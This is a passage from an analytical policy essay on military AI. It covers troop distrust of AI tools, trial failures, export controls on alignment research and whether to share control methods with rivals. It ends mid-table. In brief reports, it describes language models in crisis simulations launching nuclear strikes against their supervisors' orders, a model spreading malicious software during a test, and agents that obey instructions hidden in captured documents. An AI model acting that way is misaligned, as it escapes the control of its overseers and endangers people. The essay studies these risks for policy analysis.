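Defenders of premise 1 can reply that neglecting control limits how much a military's AI gets used, because troops avoid tools they don't trust. Civilian experience makes this plausible. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work manually. Only 9% said they trusted AI with complex tasks. Soldiers have more at stake than office workers, but commanders can also order them to use the tool.

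Failures in US trials give some direct evidence. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. In a test some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a supplier of the boats' control software. *As Pentagon Races to Deploy AI, Operational Challenges Highlight Risks* (Spredemann, 2026) describes mixed results from US military testing over the year to February 2026, including systems that stalled and software that behaved unpredictably outside controlled environments. Few details of trials later in 2026 are public.

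In the drone-boat case, poor control delayed the programme. A defender of the strategy could answer that trials exist to find such faults, and that it is better for a boat to stall off California in 2025 than near Taiwan in a war. That is fair if the faults are fixed before the boats go into service.

Ukraine is the better test because its forces have strong reason to hurry. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after some crashed or missed their targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the enemy camouflages them. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for the article leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, which Matviyuk said was to protect civilians.

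These companies want more autonomy, and Matviyuk thinks automatic targeting already works in large offensives against targets in the open. But the companies hold back where the technology performs badly. Their restraint supports the reply, although they mostly lack reliable target recognition, which better cameras and training data may improve more than alignment research would. The evidence also comes from only a few manufacturers, so it may not describe every Ukrainian unit.

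Distrust works as a check only when users see the failures. Suppose a soldier uses a tool ten times a day. If it fails once in 50 uses, the soldier sees a failure about every five days and soon stops relying on it. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, the soldier sees one about every 1,000 days, which is longer than most deployments. The tool will seem perfect to the soldier, although a force of 1,000 such soldiers would have about one failure a day.

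Where a failure occurs also affects whether the person responsible learns of it. A drone pilot sees the crash, but an officer who approves a strike from a distant headquarters may never learn that the building was a school. Bloomberg's account of Central Command suggests too much trust in Maven, and the Patriot's crews also trusted their system too much in 2003. A system can encourage misplaced trust by reporting high confidence. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence.

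The reply therefore holds for frequent failures that the user can see. It is much weaker for rare or distant failures, including most harm to foreign civilians. To catch those, a military has to want control enough to look for errors.

The strategy ties future funding mainly to how much people use each system and what it achieves, so troops' distrust of a system could reduce its funding. But it also puts funding at risk for exercises that don't use AI, which gives units a reason to use tools they doubt. If they do, high usage will reflect obedience as much as trust.

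### Low demand or poor supply

A military may have weak control over its AI systems because it doesn't much want control, or because it wants control that nobody can yet provide. Both can lead to the same accidents, so the way to tell them apart is to look at whether the military spends money, assigns staff or accepts delays when doing so would give it more control.

The American evidence includes signs of both low demand for controllable AI and a lack of supply. A military that has little demand for control keeps safety posts empty when it could fill them, omits control from its requirements and fields a system that has failed its tests. A military facing a supply problem writes the requirements, offers the money and still finds no adequate product.

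| What happened | What it suggests | What complicates the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten responsible-AI posts were vacant, with little prospect of filling them | Low demand | The office was reorganising |
| Central Command's civilian-casualty team fell from ten people to one | Low demand for protecting civilians | Commanders may still want control that protects their own troops |
| The Pentagon paused the drone-boat software contract | Real demand for reliability | It is one contract, and the failures endangered American crews |
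| The Marine Corps lacked responsible-AI tools on classified networks | Poor supply | The Pentagon could pay to adapt the tools |
| Air Force suppliers did not reveal how their models work | Poor supply | Contracts could require more openness |
| DARPA funds AI Forge to study control | Demand for methods that do not exist yet | The awards are small beside the Pentagon's AI contracts |

The Marine Corps and Air Force complaints come from GAO's survey, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Another GAO review, described in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and other departments. It found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from them, which makes it harder to improve testing. The government could fix this supply problem itself, without any advance in alignment.

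Different parts of the Pentagon also want different things. Operators want equipment that won't kill them, and DARPA wants methods that might take years to develop. NSPM-11's assurance pillar commits the White House to control on paper, while the defence secretary judges project leaders by speed. The evidence suggests fairly strong demand for reliability that protects American forces and much weaker demand for checks that protect foreign civilians. The military would probably buy an alignment advance that protected its own forces, but might not use one that protected only foreign civilians.

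Clearer evidence would come from a new model that performs well but fails a control test on its 29th day. If the Pentagon holds it back and pays for repairs, the main problem is a short supply of controllable AI. If the Barrier Removal Board waives the requirement, demand for control is low, at least when it means a delay.

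## Whether a rival state would see alignment advances as weapons engineering

A military can want controllable AI without regarding alignment research as part of weapons engineering. The argument's conclusion that a state at war will regard it that way is a prediction about officials who mostly keep their views secret. The public evidence is what governments write, what they restrict by law, what they order their spies to collect, and a few cases in which they intervened to slow research.

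### Four tests

An official deciding whether a piece of research counts as a weapons advance would probably look at four things:

- **Funding:** whether a military paid for it.
- **Purpose:** whether the researchers designed it for a weapon or a military operation.
- **Directness:** how much further engineering it would take to improve a system already in service.
- **Enemy use:** whether the other side could use it.

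Funding and purpose are the easiest to check, because papers usually name their sponsors and describe their aims, but neither is a good guide to what the work can do. The Pentagon paid for the network that became the internet, but few people consider email a weapon. The chemists who discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 were not trying to build a bomb, yet within two years American physicists were withholding papers on fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that such papers had vanished from foreign journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

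Keeping an alignment advance secret makes sense only if an enemy could use it, doesn't already have it, and would need a long time to find it alone.

### What "controllable" means in Chinese official writing

Chinese officials often write about controllable AI, but they use "controllable" in two senses. One is close to the American sense. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN weapons conference, calling on countries to keep weapons under human control and make sure that people can stop them at any time. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 similarly calls for AI to always remain under human control.

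The other sense is freedom from foreign suppliers. Xi Jinping used both senses in April 2025, at a Politburo study session on AI. He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he also wanted China to have "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software. A Chinese article on controllable military AI may therefore be about replacing American chips, and have nothing to do with how a model behaves. (The two concerns also meet in Washington, where NSPM-11 asks for AI that commanders can correct and that no company can switch off.)

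Chinese military experts' writing for each other is better evidence than a paper written for a UN conference, which mainly shows what a government wants other governments to believe. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts worried about poor data, inadequate testing, and AI that commanders could not understand well enough to trust. The articles came out no later than 2022, before language models spread through armed forces, but they still suggest that some Chinese experts had reached the argument's first premise on their own.

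CSET's 2025 study of Chinese military contract notices, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found civilian companies and universities among the suppliers of military AI. The funding test is hard to apply to such suppliers, because a university laboratory could develop a training method with civilian money and later sell the result to the army.

Chinese military researchers have also used American AI directly. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists a Chinese military system called ChatBIT among tools for command and control, at the demonstration stage. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had built it on Llama, Meta's openly released model, and had trained it further to answer questions on military subjects. Such training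 is a standard, publicly documented way to make a model follow instructions, and the researchers thought the result useful. This is good evidence that a rival military would use these methods, but weaker evidence that Chinese officers regard them as weapons engineering, since armies also use plenty of ordinary software.

Chinese scholars follow American policy closely as well. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11, appeared less than three weeks after President Trump signed the memorandum. The paper discusses the memorandum alongside an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI. But this is a university's analysis, and the Chinese army may see things differently.

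Beijing does not describe foreign alignment research as military technology in any of these official texts. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't see the research that way, because the Chinese armed forces keep much of their writing internal, and an intelligence service that wanted a foreign laboratory's methods would have no reason to announce it.

### What American spies have orders to collect

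The United States has published more about its intelligence priorities. In section 4(e) of NSPM-11, the White House ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI technologies, uses of AI, and "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to national security, economic security or competitiveness. The State Department must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies, as appropriate.

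The mention of governance is more unusual. If a rival army stopped requiring an officer to approve each attack by a drone swarm, American commanders would want to know before they faced the swarm. The order could also cover a rival's rules for testing AI or withdrawing a faulty system. American officials evidently think a rival's control of its AI can matter to US security, whether that control is good or bad.

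The memorandum does not mention alignment by name. It defines the "AI technology stack" as running from chips and data centres to models, applications and the security measures that protect them. A Chinese method that made planning agents more dependable would presumably fall within that definition, but so would a cheaper cooling system for data centres. An order to collect intelligence on something does not classify it as a weapon, since intelligence agencies also collect information on foreign harvests.

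Section 4(c) of the memorandum also gave agencies until about 3 October 2026 to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. These could include vetting staff, protecting data centres, and guarding against "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lawfare's summary of the previous administration's October 2024 memorandum, which NSPM-11 replaced, also describes a section on protecting American AI from foreign espionage.

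Protecting a model from theft also protects its alignment training, at least partly. A thief who copied all of Claude would get its ability to follow instructions and its refusals, along with its other skills. Distillation would transfer some of this behaviour. But neither copying nor distillation would necessarily reveal how Anthropic produced the behaviour, so the thief might not be able to repeat the training on a different model. Alignment methods may be harder to steal than aligned models unless the developer has published them, and most developers publish a good deal.

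NSPM-11 also has a classified annex, due by early September 2026. If the government has taken a position on foreign alignment research, the annex would be a natural place for it.

### Export controls on control technology

Export law requires a government to decide, item by item, what counts as military. The two main sets of US rules are the State Department's arms regulations, which cover items on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's regulations, which cover dual-use goods and less sensitive military ones.

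The aircraft category of eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* includes drone flight-control systems with swarming capability, meaning that the drones interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. US law can therefore give a drone's flight controls the legal status of a weapon because of what they enable a group of drones to do, even if the drones are unarmed.

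The same category also lists flight controls that adapt to damage or failure, such as those that could keep an aircraft flying after it loses part of a wing. A rule published by govinfo extends Commerce controls to technology required to develop or produce certain parts of these systems. This ability to adapt is robustness in almost the memorandum's sense, and the government has treated it as a military property for years.

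The law treats ground vehicles differently. When the State Department revised the Munitions List, it explained that the type of control a vehicle uses is irrelevant to its classification (Federal Register, 2025). A robot vehicle has to meet the same criteria as one with a driver, whatever software steers it. Some export rules are also being loosened. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule carries out a presidential order to speed up exports of American civil drones to foreign partners, provided the buyers are not foreign adversaries and the drones are unlikely to end up in programmes of concern (Federal Register, 2026).

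General alignment methods, such as preference training and interpretability, have no entry on the Munitions List, and the rules exempt public-domain information even about technologies that do. Under the arms regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, information is public if people can get it from bookshops, libraries, patents or open conferences in the US, among other sources. Fundamental research at accredited American universities also counts if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and share them broadly. This definition has changed little since the 2016 Code of Federal Regulations, despite a decade of progress in AI. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Other Exclusions*, a guide for researchers, also includes websites open to the public.

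An alignment paper on a public website can therefore generally cross borders freely, and an engineer in a Chinese weapons laboratory can read it the day it appears. Companies do much of this research, so it matters to them which export rules apply. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* explains that the arms regulations recognise fundamental research only at accredited institutions of higher learning in the US, whereas the Commerce rules also recognise it elsewhere. Alignment methods are not on the Munitions List, so the more generous Commerce rules would normally apply to a company laboratory.

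The exemption covers information but not machines, which can produce odd results. In the 1990s, when encryption software was still on the Munitions List, the programmer Phil Zimmermann published the source code of his encryption program as a printed book. The book could legally leave the country, and people abroad could scan it and rebuild the program. A researcher today could publish a swarm's equations and still need a licence to ship the flight controller.

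Researchers can also lose the exemption by accepting certain contract terms. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that it may lapse if a university agrees to prepublication review, sponsor approval of publications, or controls on foreign staff. If a university team accepts Pentagon money to make drone swarms more predictable and lets the sponsor withhold papers, its results might be controlled technical data, even though the same mathematics would have been uncontrolled under a civilian grant. Publication terms therefore matter in DARPA-funded alignment projects such as AICRAFT.

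Congress can impose far stricter controls, as it has for nuclear weapons. Under US law, information on their design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen with no government funding, but there is no equivalent rule for AI.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI researchers to have less freedom than they do now. They argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, and that officials unsure how much an advance matters may restrict too much as a precaution. Because AI hardware is already subject to controls, they think similar controls on software and algorithms are likely, and they warn of publication blackouts and limits on researchers' travel. One of them works at the US Army War College, though they write in a personal capacity. Their reasoning is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the restrictions they fear would target AI in general,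 not alignment specifically.

### Three published advances

The tests become more useful when applied to particular pieces of work. For preference training, a good case is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford University. It does without the separate reward model that older preference training needs. For each answer, let Δ be the natural logarithm of how much more likely the model is to give that answer now than before training. The method takes the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B to be

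1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(Δ(A) − Δ(B)))),

and adjusts the model until these chances fit the choices that people really made. The constant *β* sets how far the model has to move from its starting point to express a given preference. If *β* is 0.1, Δ(A) is 10 and Δ(B) is −10, the chance is about 88%.

A civilian university developed this method to make language models more useful, so neither its funding nor its purpose looks military. It could improve a military planning agent fairly directly, but only after officers had compared thousands of draft plans. A rival can certainly use it, since Alibaba has already trained models in its Qwen series with it. American censorship of the method would therefore protect nothing.

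The interpretability example is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a free set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates the activity at one point inside a model as a sum of a few patterns, chosen from the thousands it has learned. Many of these patterns match recognisable concepts. A military could look for a pattern that becomes active only when a planted signal appears, which might expose a backdoor. But these autoencoders fit only Gemma 2, so a military would have to train new ones for its own models, and they would help it find faults but not fix them.

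*Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), by Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China, describes ten palm-sized drones that flew as a swarm through a bamboo forest without satellite navigation or an outside computer. Each drone mapped the obstacles with its own camera, sent the others its planned path, and recalculated that path whenever a collision looked likely. The team had civilian uses in mind, such as disaster relief.

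| Advance | Funding | Purpose | Directness | Enemy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's preference training | Civilian university | More useful language models | Moderate for planning agents, low for small drones | Already happening |
| DeepMind's interpretability tools | Company | Safety research | Low: they help to find faults | Possible, after training new tools for each model |
| Zhejiang's swarm controller | Chinese state university | Civilian flight in cluttered places | High: drones that avoid collisions and stay together | Likely, on suitable drones |

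The swarm controller is the only one of the three that comes close to a weapons advance, because it does what the Munitions List entry describes. It would still need a larger airframe, a warhead and a radio link that survives jamming. But an American official who read the paper in 2022 would have had good reason to send it to the people who defend bases against drones.

The controller, however, is closer to the assured-autonomy work described earlier than to alignment research in the usual sense. Its designers wrote down what each drone should minimise, such as flight time and the risk of collision, and the drone calculates a path, so nobody had to worry that it had learned the wrong goal.

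A military version passes every test. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *U.S. military plans deployment of swarms of autonomous unmanned aerial vehicles* describes an American project for cheap cruise missiles that coordinate their attacks and change targets in flight. The Georgia Tech Research Institute led work on its autonomy software, and details of the project are limited. Universities can therefore do weapons engineering, and a government can withhold the parts it cares about without restricting the whole field.

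An alignment advance could end up in the same class. If a defence contractor found a way to train Maven's successor to recommend half as many wrong targets, and tested it on real operational data, the work would have military funding and a military purpose. It would also be directly useful, and a rival would want it. Officials would probably protect the data, the test results and the tuned model, and might not much care that the underlying method had appeared at a conference years before.

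### The pause in code-breaking research

In early December 2026, news reports revealed that the US government had tried to slow a line of civilian AI research for national security reasons. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post, said Google had paused too. Reuters' sources said Google paused in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October.

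*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI laboratories had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The laboratories had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

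Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded with a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies consider them no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

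Reuters reported that the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial models can find, and a first look at any significant result. It was not clear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that such decisions belong to the government, but called encryption "a little bit of special case".

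This research looks no more military than the Stanford method in its funding or purpose. Private companies paid for it to test their own products. The government intervened in the Stanford case because the work was directly useful and an enemy could use it. A state that can break a code can read the messages it protects without building a weapon. If alignment advances had both features to the same degree, officials would probably make a similar request, regardless of who had paid for the work.

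Alignment advances are mostly less directly useful against a rival than weaknesses in its codes. If China learns of a flaw in an American code, it can use the flaw against Americans at once. A better way to train agents would make China's own agents better behaved, and whether that harms Americans depends on what China does with them.

A flaw in a cryptographic standard is also worth much less once banks, companies and armies have moved to new standards, though it may still open messages recorded earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Secrecy about an alignment method has no comparable end date, so a government that decided to hide one would have to hide it indefinitely or accept that the rival will eventually catch up.

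The NSA has spent decades trying to control cryptography and has the specialists to judge which research is dangerous, but no agency has a comparable role in alignment research. An official who wanted to stop a paper on preference training would have to explain which secret it revealed, and the answer would usually be unclear.

Critics doubt that secrecy will work even for codes. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, who argued that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A clearance rule could bar foreign employees from continuing research that they had begun themselves. Wheatley also cites estimates that the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. VandeHei traces the private talks to the summer of 2026, so a rival 90 days behind might have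 reached the same point by December. (A general lag of 90 days says little about any one problem, which a rival could solve much sooner or later.)

The same criticism applies more strongly to alignment, because researchers in many countries have been publishing alignment methods and testing each other's for years. A flaw in a code, by contrast, can stay hidden if the only team that found it tells nobody.

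### What a war might change

The US is already at war. During the fighting with Iran, DARPA published the research agenda for AI Forge, its programme on AI control, and Anthropic published detailed accounts of how its models had misbehaved. The US government has not publicly ordered researchers to stop publishing on alignment. Anyone who expects a state at war to restrict such research has to explain why the US has been publicly asking for more of it.

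The usual explanation would be that Iran doesn't build frontier models, so it has few systems on which to use the latest alignment methods, and the US loses little if Iranian engineers read about them. China could use almost all of them, so a war with China would be a much better test. The Iran war provides little evidence of how the US would behave in one.

The public record is also incomplete. The NSA's talks with the laboratories stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The reasons are mostly unknown. These interventions could have included a request about an alignment method, although nobody has reported one.

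Espionage cases would show more directly what a rival values. US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets for the benefit of Chinese companies and the Chinese government. The files were about chips and the software that runs large data centres, as one would expect from a thief who wants capability and can read about alignment for free. If spies started targeting unpublished alignment work, such as a laboratory's training data or its records of which methods failed, that would be much stronger evidence that a rival saw alignment as worth fighting over.

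This account of a war between two AI powers is inference. Officials would probably start by protecting what is closest to their own forces, including tuned models, data from military users and test results that reveal how each system fails. The enemy could exploit a list of failures within days. Officials might then restrict new methods from leading laboratories, especially if one side's agents had begun to misbehave badly enough to lose it battles. A method that fixed the problem would then give as direct a military advantage as breaking an enemy code, and its civilian origin would not exempt it from restriction, just as it did not exempt the fission papers in 1940.

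Officials would have less reason to restrict the general literature. Much of it is already available abroad, researchers from many countries write it, and an army that needs better control over its own AI depends on those researchers continuing to work together. An exhausted or frightened government might restrict it anyway, because a minister is more likely to lose office for letting the enemy have something useful than for slowing a field that few voters have heard of.

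## Whether a rival's controllable weapons are a threat or a protection

A government that could keep an alignment advance from its rival would still have to decide whether to do so. Better control makes the rival's weapons more usable, so the rival would probably field more of them. But it also makes them less likely to attack by mistake or without orders, and some of those attacks could hit the country that withheld the advance.

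The argument for withholding alignment research from a rival is mostly about how the rival would deliberately use its weapons. Commanders who trust their drones send them on more missions, and farther from any operator. Control also removes weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If a rival's planning agents obey instructions hidden in captured documents, the other side can plant such instructions. It would lose that option if it showed the rival how to train agents to ignore them. A leader who is confident that drones won't stray across a border may also fly them closer to it.

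The argument for sharing is that it could prevent accidents. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but another officer might have reported an attack. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American forces, an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and killed all 176 people aboard. In both cases, better identification by a hostile military would have made people outside that military safer.

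AI that advises leaders could create a similar danger. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulated crises in which language models played national decision-makers. In one experiment, all five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In another, with 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. These were text simulations with models that are now old, so the results give little idea of how often a real system would behave this way. But if a rival's model ignored an order not to launch, it would be as dangerous to the rival's enemies as to the rival.

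### How the permissive action link works

The closest historical case is the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases that December found some of the weapons loaded on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry.

President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments of nuclear weapons until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, Kennedy decided to buy locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands. The order covered American-held weapons as well as allied ones, so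 he was not worried only about allies.

The lock is a switch in the weapon's arming circuit. While the switch is open, it blocks the signals that prepare the weapon to explode. The operator receives a code with the order to use the weapon and enters it to close the switch. Early locks used codes of about four digits, which gives 10,000 possibilities. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would need about 14 hours on average. Later designs therefore had longer codes, of up to 12 digits, and shut down after a few wrong attempts. With five attempts, the chance of guessing the code is one in 2,000 for four digits and one in 200 billion for 12. Designers also buried the switch deep inside the weapon to make it hard for a thief to wire around.

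This kind of lock checks whether the user has authority, not whether the order is a good one. It also works only if the military uses it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command kept the code for a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until the 1970s to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Once the locks were on their way, Kennedy could resume sending nuclear weapons to Europe, which Soviet generals almost certainly did not welcome. But the locks also gave the Soviets less reason to fear that an allied pilot or a deranged sergeant would start a nuclear war.

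### What America told the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviets to know about the locks and consider building their own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Soviet Union later developed locking devices, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed.

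Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with three later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). The United States had reason to fear accidents or theft in all four, but it shared more safety technology in some than in others. Ding argues that this is because some safety technology is much harder to pass on than the rest.

The idea of a coded switch can be explained in a sentence, and Soviet engineers could build one without seeing an American weapon. A more advanced lock sits deep inside the warhead and has to work with the parts around it. Helping another country install one takes practical knowledge that nobody has fully written down, so experts from both sides have to work together. The helpers may reveal how their own weapons work, and the recipients may worry about what the helpers learn. Ding argues that governments are more likely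 to accept these risks when scientists on the two sides already trust each other.

In the 1990s, American and Russian weapons laboratories did build that trust, and they worked together for years to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories also began exchanges that decade. Chinese scientists were interested in the locks, but the ties were weaker and the United States did not share the technology. In 1999, a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges collapsed.

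The United States gave Pakistan only the simpler kind of help. After the September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the US had spent almost $100 million on secret assistance, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. The Bush administration considered sharing permissive action links but decided not to, partly because of legal limits on helping other countries with nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might hide a way to disable their weapons. (The White House shows a similar suspicion of AI companies in NSPM-11.) Pakistan says it has developed its own locks.

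Four cases in which the same country did the sharing can't establish what causes states to share. Russia in the 1990s was also on much better terms with Washington than China was, so politics may explain both the scientific ties and the cooperation. Ding's distinction is still useful for AI. A published training method is like the speech in Michigan, because anyone can take the idea and use it alone. Helping a rival's engineers align a particular military model would be more like working with them on the inside of a warhead.

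### When sharing pays

A simple model with illustrative numbers can combine the two effects of better control. Suppose a rival fields 100 autonomous systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. Suppose the United States then shares methods that cut the rate to 0.2%, and the rival fields 300 systems because it trusts them more. The expected number falls to 300 × 0.002 = 0.6 a year.

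Sharing has prevented 0.4 accidents a year, but the US now faces 200 more enemy systems. If an accident costs the US *A*, and each extra system costs it *S* per year, sharing pays when

0.4 × *A* > 200 × *S*,

which means that one accident has to cost the US more than 500 times as much as one extra enemy system.

| Systems fielded after sharing | Expected accidents a year | Accidents avoided | Extra systems | Sharing pays if one accident costs more than |
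|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Nothing: it always pays |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 | 167 extra systems |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 200 | 500 extra systems |
| 400 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 300 | 1,500 extra systems |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0 | 400 | It never pays |

The threshold rises quickly because a larger fleet threatens the US more and also has more accidents, which offsets the gain in safety. At 500 systems, the rival has five times as many weapons as before and the same number of accidents.

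The model helps explain why sharing made sense for nuclear locks. An accidental nuclear launch could kill millions of people, while one more warhead in an arsenal of thousands changes little, so an accident probably does far more than 500 times as much harm as an extra weapon. But a small armed drone that goes astray might kill a few people, and an extra drone that works properly might kill as many on every mission. For weapons like that, a country at war would usually do better not to share its methods.

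Some AI systems are closer to the nuclear case. An error in software that helps leaders interpret a missile warning could be catastrophic, and so could a cyber agent that copies itself beyond its owner's control. Anthropic's Mythos 5 got malicious software onto outside systems during a test, and a military agent could do much more damage. There is a good case for helping even a bitter enemy avoid such failures.

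In the model, the rival would field only 100 systems without help. But the US used AI widely in Iran before it had settled how to control it, and a rival in a hurry might do the same. If the rival would field 300 systems anyway, sharing the methods would cut its expected accidents from three a year to 0.6 without adding any weapons. So the objection that militaries put speed before control also weakens the case for secrecy.

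Other changes favour withholding. Many accidents will hurt the rival or a third country, not the US. If only one accident in five affects the US, the threshold in the original example rises from 500 to 2,500. The rival might also take more risks with weapons it trusts, which would increase the number of accidents again.

### Why alignment is not a lock

A permissive action link is separate from the explosive it guards, so a country can explain the basic idea without explaining how to build a bomb. Learning about these coded switches did not give Soviet engineers a better warhead. Alignment training is harder to share safely because it can't be separated from the model in this way. Preference training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, and it makes the model more useful as well as better behaved, so a rival that learned how to do it would get a better planning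 agent.

The difference is smaller than it first appears. Ding's account suggests that advanced nuclear locks were hard to share because they were not fully separable either. Some ways of controlling AI, on the other hand, are quite separate from the model, such as a run-time monitor or a gate that checks an agent's permissions. A country could share these without explaining how it trains its best systems. (They would still make the rival's weapons more usable, as the locks did for Kennedy.)

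It is also harder to check what a rival has done with a method. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can establish that an AI model will obey a recall order, and Fujimoto and Benz think interpretability research is too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. The US did not inspect Soviet locks either, so sharing can make sense without verification. But the US would have to guess at the accident rate in the model above, and might never find out whether its help had reduced that rate.

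Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on work by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Governments ran the nuclear weapons laboratories and could decide what their scientists told foreigners, whereas AI companies have mostly decided for themselves which alignment methods to publish.

### Proposals for AI

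*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state racing to build AI far more capable than people threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the AI. Losing control would endanger every country, while a state that kept control could use the AI to dominate its rivals, threatening their survival. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, whether by covertly degrading training runs or by physically attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

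On this view, giving alignment methods to a state that is close to dominance would only replace one danger with another, so the solution is to deter it from seeking dominance. To keep that deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear rules for escalation, some transparency about what happens in data centres, and building the centres far from cities. But secretly sabotaging a rival's training run could make matters worse, because the rival might be left with a model that is still powerful but less controllable, and might deploy it without noticing the problem. The argument also applies only to bids for dominance, so it is not a reason to want an ordinary drone to malfunction near a border.

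Most proposals for cooperation between the United States and China are more modest. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two countries exchange technical best practices on cyber threats, people misusing AI to make weapons, and reliability failures. They would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They also want each delegation to include technical experts alongside senior officials, because a 2024 meeting between the two governments in Geneva stalled. That advice fits Ding's finding that trust between scientists matters.

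Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues reached a similar position in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They asked whether cooperating on a topic could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They found research on verification and on shared protocols potentially suitable for cooperation.

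The same test applies to the methods in earlier sections. The table gives a rough judgement of what each would do for the country that shared it and for its rival.

| What a country could share | How it would benefit | What its rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
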